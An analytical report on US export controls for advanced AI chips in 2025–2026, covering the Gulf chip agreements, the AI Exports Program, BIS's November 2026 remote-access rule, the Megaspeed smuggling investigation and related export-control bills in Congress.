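Elizabeth Warren objected to the exemption for another reason. She said that the member of the UAE's ruling family behind G42 and the state-backed investment company MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. BIS had promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. This doesn't prove that the investments influenced the rule, and the UAE's military help gave officials a separate reason to favour it. But favouritism is harder to rule out under individual deals than under a formula that applies to every company.

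### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain announced its first deal with Nvidia in May 2025, when Trump visited Riyadh. It planned to buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, but had to wait until November for American approval of its first 35,000. By September 2026 it also had AMD, Microsoft and xAI as partners and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

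TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia for customers there "and beyond". In October, Humain and Nvidia agreed on another 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

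Qatar's agreement followed on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Buyers must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance.

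The announced limit is a number of chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule used TPP. If QAI bought only B300s, its share would have a TPP of about 5.4 billion, slightly more than a validated company's maximum under Biden. If it bought only Rubin chips, the figure would be about 14 billion. Unless the agreement contains an unannounced performance limit, Qatar will gain more computing power by waiting for newer chips.

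Chip deliveries are hard to measure because governments and companies usually announce the number of chips before a project and the megawatts after it. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the developer had completed two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts. That is enough to power about 100,000 Blackwell chips, at roughly two kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. But a finished building may not have its computers yet, and 200 megawatts is only 4% of the capacity the two presidents announced.

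### Selling the whole stack

On 23 July 2025, the day he released the Action Plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting the American AI technology stack. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* dates the programme's launch to 21 October.

The Commerce Department did not ask for proposals from permanent groups of companies, which it calls "pre-set consortia", until April 2026. Each consortium had to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) says the terms excluded Chinese companies and technologies. By July, companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

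On 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the leaders, and stresses that selection brings government support but no export contract. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers. The chosen groups also get priority referrals for federal loans and faster export control reviews, though these can still end in refusal.

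Not all the packages centre on chips. In Stan (2026), *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, the software company Salesforce describes an offer built around its own cloud platform, data tools and AI agents. A foreign ministry that bought it would depend on American technology without importing any processors. Such a sale would serve the goal of wide use with little risk of diversion, since the buyer would have no chips to resell.

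Sixteen months after Trump's order, the programme had produced a list of approved sellers but no announced sales of its own. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June that officials might approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The 33 selections do not show whether that has happened. A better test would be whether any buyer that was about to choose a Chinese supplier changed its mind because of American financing or diplomacy.

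Since 30 November, the department has also let companies apply for support for a particular foreign deal and supply only the parts the customer wants. This should suit buyers who already have their own data centre or prefer a local model, though it moves away from the original idea of exporting the whole stack.

### Rules or deals?

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Trump's approach before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
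| Who decides | BIS, under published limits | The White House and Commerce Department, in talks with each government; BIS licenses or exempts buyers |
| Countries affected | All | Mainly those that already needed licences |
| Limits on quantity | TPP caps by country and company | Numbers of chips in individual agreements; none for most other countries |
| Conditions | Published security standards; most computing power stays in the United States and allied countries | Security terms for each agreement, largely unpublished; often investment in the United States |
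| Protection against diversion | Caps, approved data centres and reporting | Approved buyers, customer checks and monitoring by BIS |

The Diffusion Rule would have let a company work out in advance how many chips it could send to a country. It would also have treated Poland, a US military ally, the same as Kazakhstan. Trump's officials negotiate with individual countries, so they can reward a government for particular help, as they did with the UAE, and ask for more concessions from one that wants more chips. The disadvantage is that the outcome depends on the negotiators and on whether they would delay a large investment because of a security concern.

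The approaches also limit diversion differently. A national cap restricts how many chips can be diverted through a country, even if BIS never identifies the smugglers. The cap would not have stopped smuggling altogether, because a smuggler could have set up several companies and ordered just under 1,700 H100s through each. The Gulf agreements rely on knowing the buyer. G42 has a great deal to lose if BIS finds its chips in China, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But in July 2026 BIS stopped reviewing each sale to G42 before the chips leave.

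The biggest gap was in countries that had neither a cap nor an agreement. From May 2025 until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia could import any number of advanced chips without a licence, even though American officials were worried enough about smuggling there to draft a rule in the first two months of that period. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company that wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year would have needed a licence or an approved data centre.

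## Why did controls tighten again in late 2026?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the Malaysian gap on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amends ten parts of the export regulations. It took effect on the day it was published, so companies had to comply before the comment period ended.

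### How the remote-access control works

BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing time is not an export. It kept part of that position and regulated the hardware instead. A company now needs a licence to export or pass on an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant volume of computing power. The rule also applies when the data centre's customers are companies from Macau or the rest of Country Group D:5, or subsidiaries of any of these companies. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally such as Japan.

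"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. Because BIS counts total performance, it takes fewer chips to reach the threshold with each new, more powerful generation.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
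| B300 | about 54,000 | about 220 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 86 |

That is too little to train a leading model in a reasonable time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. A company below the threshold could repeat the run, but would need nearly three times as long. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's control on model weights would have begun. That many chips would be enough for research, small models and a modest online service.

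An operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system. It is less clear whether the limit applies if a Chinese company rents 700 H200s from each of five unconnected operators. That arrangement would not help the company much to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But it could easily answer users' questions from five separate places, so the control is probably weaker on inference than on training.

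The obligation continues after the first sale. If a data centre in Jakarta buys chips for local banks and later rents them to Alibaba, whoever makes that change may need a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase. Reexporters also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is indirect, probably because an operator that already has its chips and keeps the same customer isn't exporting anything. BIS can still stop it from buying the next generation of chips, which matters a lot to a company whose customers want the newest ones.

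BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. BIS's own advice had given operators good reason to think it allowed such rentals.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products a shopper sees or which video plays next. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary because of TikTok, and so are Chinese online retailers with customers abroad.

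The exemption depends on someone being able to tell one use from another, which is difficult because the same chips can train a recommender system or a language model. In 2022, by contrast, BIS controlled sales to every buyer in China, citing military-civil fusion.

This is more realistic for rented chips than for exported ones, because the operator has the machines in its own building and can measure how heavily a customer uses them. But customers usually expect their data and code to stay private, and the operator earns more if it asks few questions.

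### What BIS may approve

BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre abroad. With the January rule on H200 sales still in force, how BIS treats a Chinese company now depends heavily on how the company gets its computing power.

| How a Chinese company gets the chips | H200 | Blackwell |
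|---|---|---|
| Buys them for use in China, through the United States | Case-by-case review, under the January conditions | Presumption of denial |
| Buys them for its own data centre in another country | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Rents up to 12,000,000 TPP abroad | No licence under the remote-access control | No licence under the remote-access control |
| Rents more than that abroad | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |

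The last row is surprising because the control covers all the processors in entry 3A090, so on its face an operator could ask officials for permission to rent thousands of Blackwell chips to a Chinese company that has almost no chance of buying one. Officials may never approve such a request, but they did not rule it out.

The rule also fits poorly with what BIS had been approving. BIS had cleared Tencent to buy 150,000 chips. If all of them were H200s, that is about 200 times the amount at which Tencent now needs a licence to rent. Renting is arguably safer for the United States, because an operator in Singapore can cut off a customer within minutes, while a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever the US government decides. Renting also keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, as supporters of the market-share argument want.

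One practical reason for the difference is that the H200 policy came with a cap, laboratory tests and a list of approved buyers, whereas nobody in Washington had been reviewing rentals. A licence requirement lets BIS see who is renting and how much, even if it approves most applications.

### Five countries and the chip factories

BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The four Southeast Asian countries are a concern partly because the region has many new data centres and close trade links with China.

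Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. This gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets and is consistent with the Gulf agreements, in which American companies were to run most of the computing. But the exemption covers only the country requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence for chips it meant to rent to Tencent above the threshold.

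BIS threatened governments as well as companies, saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A country that sells the United States much more than it buys would probably worry most about import restrictions.

The rule's changes for chip factories deal with another way around the controls. Since January 2025, a factory making certain advanced processors has had to presume that they fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres unless it can show otherwise. This is meant to stop a Chinese company from ordering AI chips under a false description, perhaps through a small design firm in another country.

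BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is not on its approved or authorised lists. The number depends on where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered. A start-up in a restricted country may need a licence for a chip that an established American designer could order without one.

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The remote-access control would have been weak without that reach, since many chips go from Taiwan to data centres elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States.

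### How the reasons compare with those of 2022

BIS justified the November rule partly on the same grounds as the first controls, warning both times that China could use advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. But in 2022 it had concentrated on how supercomputers could help weapons designers and military planners, while in 2026 it was mainly worried about the AI models that could be trained or run on the chips.

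BIS also changed its list of dangers. It added "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation" and left out the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which it had cited in 2022 as a separate reason for controls. The omission is not surprising, because Trump's officials had generally stopped describing human rights as a purpose of American AI policy. The attention to hacking reflects how much better models had become at it.

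BIS still restricted companies by nationality and did not require evidence that a particular customer worked for the military. It called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to put advanced chips in their own buildings abroad. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because it makes little sense to bar a Chinese company from owning 1,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia but let it use 1,000 owned by another company there.

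But the logic of the rule doesn't explain why Trump's officials acted in November, since the gap had been open for years and they had left it open for almost two.

### The Megaspeed case

The immediate background was a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that had bought large quantities of Nvidia chips. In mid-November the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in a joint statement that Commerce had begun examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). By then the Justice Department was leading the case. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company.

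US authorities said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, and a reseller could have supplied Megaspeed without Nvidia's agreement.

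The most detailed allegations are in a related criminal case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, one of its employees, and a broker with conspiring to divert to China about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. The co-founder pleaded not guilty. The broker did too at first, but signed a plea agreement in September.

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that linked the case to Megaspeed. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf financed server purchases and helped arrange their shipment to China. They also allege that the Super Micro co-founder had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and send them to Megaspeed.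 The Chinese executive allegedly owns another business that develops parts for missiles and radar. No court has tested these claims yet, and Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government.

If the $2.5 billion figure is right, this one alleged scheme moved goods worth slightly more than all of Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. Other investigations were under way. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, and said the company at the centre of the controversy would audit its stock to account for all its restricted chips. If each smuggled server held eight chips, together they held about 7,300.

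Cases like these show that smuggling on a commercial scale is possible, but they are a poor measure of the total because investigators find only some of it. There is even less public evidence about remote access. Renting was legal, so no prosecutions revealed how much Chinese companies used, and neither the operators nor their customers had to report it. The February deadline may give BIS its first reasonable estimate.

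### Huang's resignation and the authorship of the rule

The affair became a political crisis in November, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive raised national security concerns. Prosecutors have not charged the executive. Huang returned as chief executive before the end of the month. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that Trump had vouched for Huang, and that Huang's return led members of both parties to call for tighter limits on chips for China. By then the Commerce Department had also restricted seven Asian companies.

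BIS announced the remote-access rule on Sunday 15 November, only days after the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal, which is fair as a description of the timing, but officials had been working on the problem for longer. Wiley's lawyers and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* both described the rule as long-awaited, and officials had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand as early as July 2025. The rule also amended ten parts of the regulations, which would have been hard to write from nothing in a few days.

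The Information suggested that publishing the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. If that was the aim, it is strange that the department's own announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

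BIS would be unlikely to credit other departments with a measure it was proud of. It may have wanted Nvidia and other companies to know whom to blame, or other officials may have insisted on the wording. Either way, the statement supports the report in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) that the scandal had exposed divisions within the administration. BIS had written the January rule on the H200 and defended it with the market-share argument, but ten months later it published a stricter rule that other departments had written.

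### The bills in Congress

Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House's China committee interviewed Huang on 1 December, and he appeared at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed that day to let three export control bills into the annual defence bill.

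According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so the sponsors needed only his approval. Each bill deals with a different part of the problem.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Brian Mast sponsored the House version, and Jim Banks, a Republican, championed the bill in the Senate. The version Mast introduced in December 2025 would also have let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips, much as it can with large arms sales.

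The Chip Security Act aims to locate chips after they leave the country. As introduced, it would require exporters to build location verification into advanced chips and to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. The Action Plan had asked officials only to explore location verification. If prosecutors are right about the servers sent through a Japanese front company, this bill would have done the most to expose those shipments.

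The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. It would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt American restrictions on sales to China, and extend US controls to their companies' products if they refused. As a law, it would leave officials less room to grant exemptions like those the Biden administration gave the Dutch and the Japanese.

The sponsors had chosen the defence bill well before the scandal. In July, Chow (2026) reported the plan to include all three measures in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The version that appeared on 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has divisions on water projects and forests.

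A day later, *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, described two of the bill's chip provisions. One would require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran. The other would limit total shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50% of what American customers receive for domestic use. The bill had not yet become law.

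The 50% limit matches the cap in the January rule on the H200. Putting it in a statute would stop Trump or a later president from raising it without Congress's approval, but Congress would also be accepting that some sales of this kind will continue. The cap's effect would depend on how officials count sales. Under the January rule, they compare each model only with its own American sales. If the law instead combined several models, including newer ones that Americans buy in large numbers, it could allow considerably more H200 sales.

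### Where the White House stood

The White House had resisted legislation a year earlier, when David Sacks opposed Mast's bill. In December 2026, Marketplace wrote that Trump might have no choice but to bargain. He can veto the defence bill, but Congress can override him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did when he vetoed the bill for 2021.

A ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, since BIS already kept those chips under a presumption of denial. But it would prevent Trump from later licensing a slowed-down version or easing the restriction in return for Chinese concessions, as officials had done with export controls in 2025. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and American negotiators could not easily offer to relax a ban that only Congress could lift.

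The most important difference between the bills and the November rule may be that BIS can suspend its rule in an afternoon. It could also keep the rule and approve every application it receives, and Chinese negotiators know this. Some of the bills' supporters presumably want to take away that discretion.

### Denial, scandal or enforcement?

The scandal explains the timing of the rule better than its contents. Prosecutors in the Megaspeed case allege smuggling, which was already a crime, while the main new control applies to renting, which was not. The country licences are a closer match, since Singapore is on the list and officials could have examined purchases by a company like Megaspeed before the chips were shipped. But a smuggler using a front company in Japan would not need a licence for Singapore until the servers moved on, and would probably not apply for one then.

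The rule also only partly follows the Action Plan's recommendations on enforcement. The plan called for location checks, better intelligence on diversion, more inspections abroad and pressure on allies. The threat of import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion somewhat resembles the plan's secondary tariffs, but the rule mostly works by requiring more licences from more companies in more places. The Biden administration usually took the same approach, as in its October 2023 rule. The Chip Security and MATCH Acts reflect the plan's ideas more clearly.

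The main evidence for a return to denial is BIS's stated intention to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, with no exception for companies without military ties. Morrison Foerster interprets the controls since 2022 as an effort to deny Chinese companies enough computing power for frontier models, whether for military or civilian purposes. The threshold fits that reading well because it is low enough to prevent large training runs but high enough to leave ordinary business unaffected.

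Yet officials who wanted denial could have applied the presumption of denial. Instead, they chose case-by-case review, exempted recommender systems and left the H200 policy in place. Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China by then, but it had chosen to do so and could apply to resume. A Chinese company could still hope to buy a large cluster for Shenzhen while needing permission to rent a small one in Singapore. Two parts of the government seem to have been acting on different ideas rather than a settled policy, as the announcement of 15 November and the reports of divisions would suggest.

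The licensing decisions due around February should make the rule's purpose clearer than its text does. The rule calls for case-by-case review, as BIS's H200 policy did, and BIS approved 879,000 chips under that policy in about six months. If BIS is as generous to data-centre operators, Chinese companies will keep most of the computing power they rent abroad, and the main change will be that BIS knows about these rentals.
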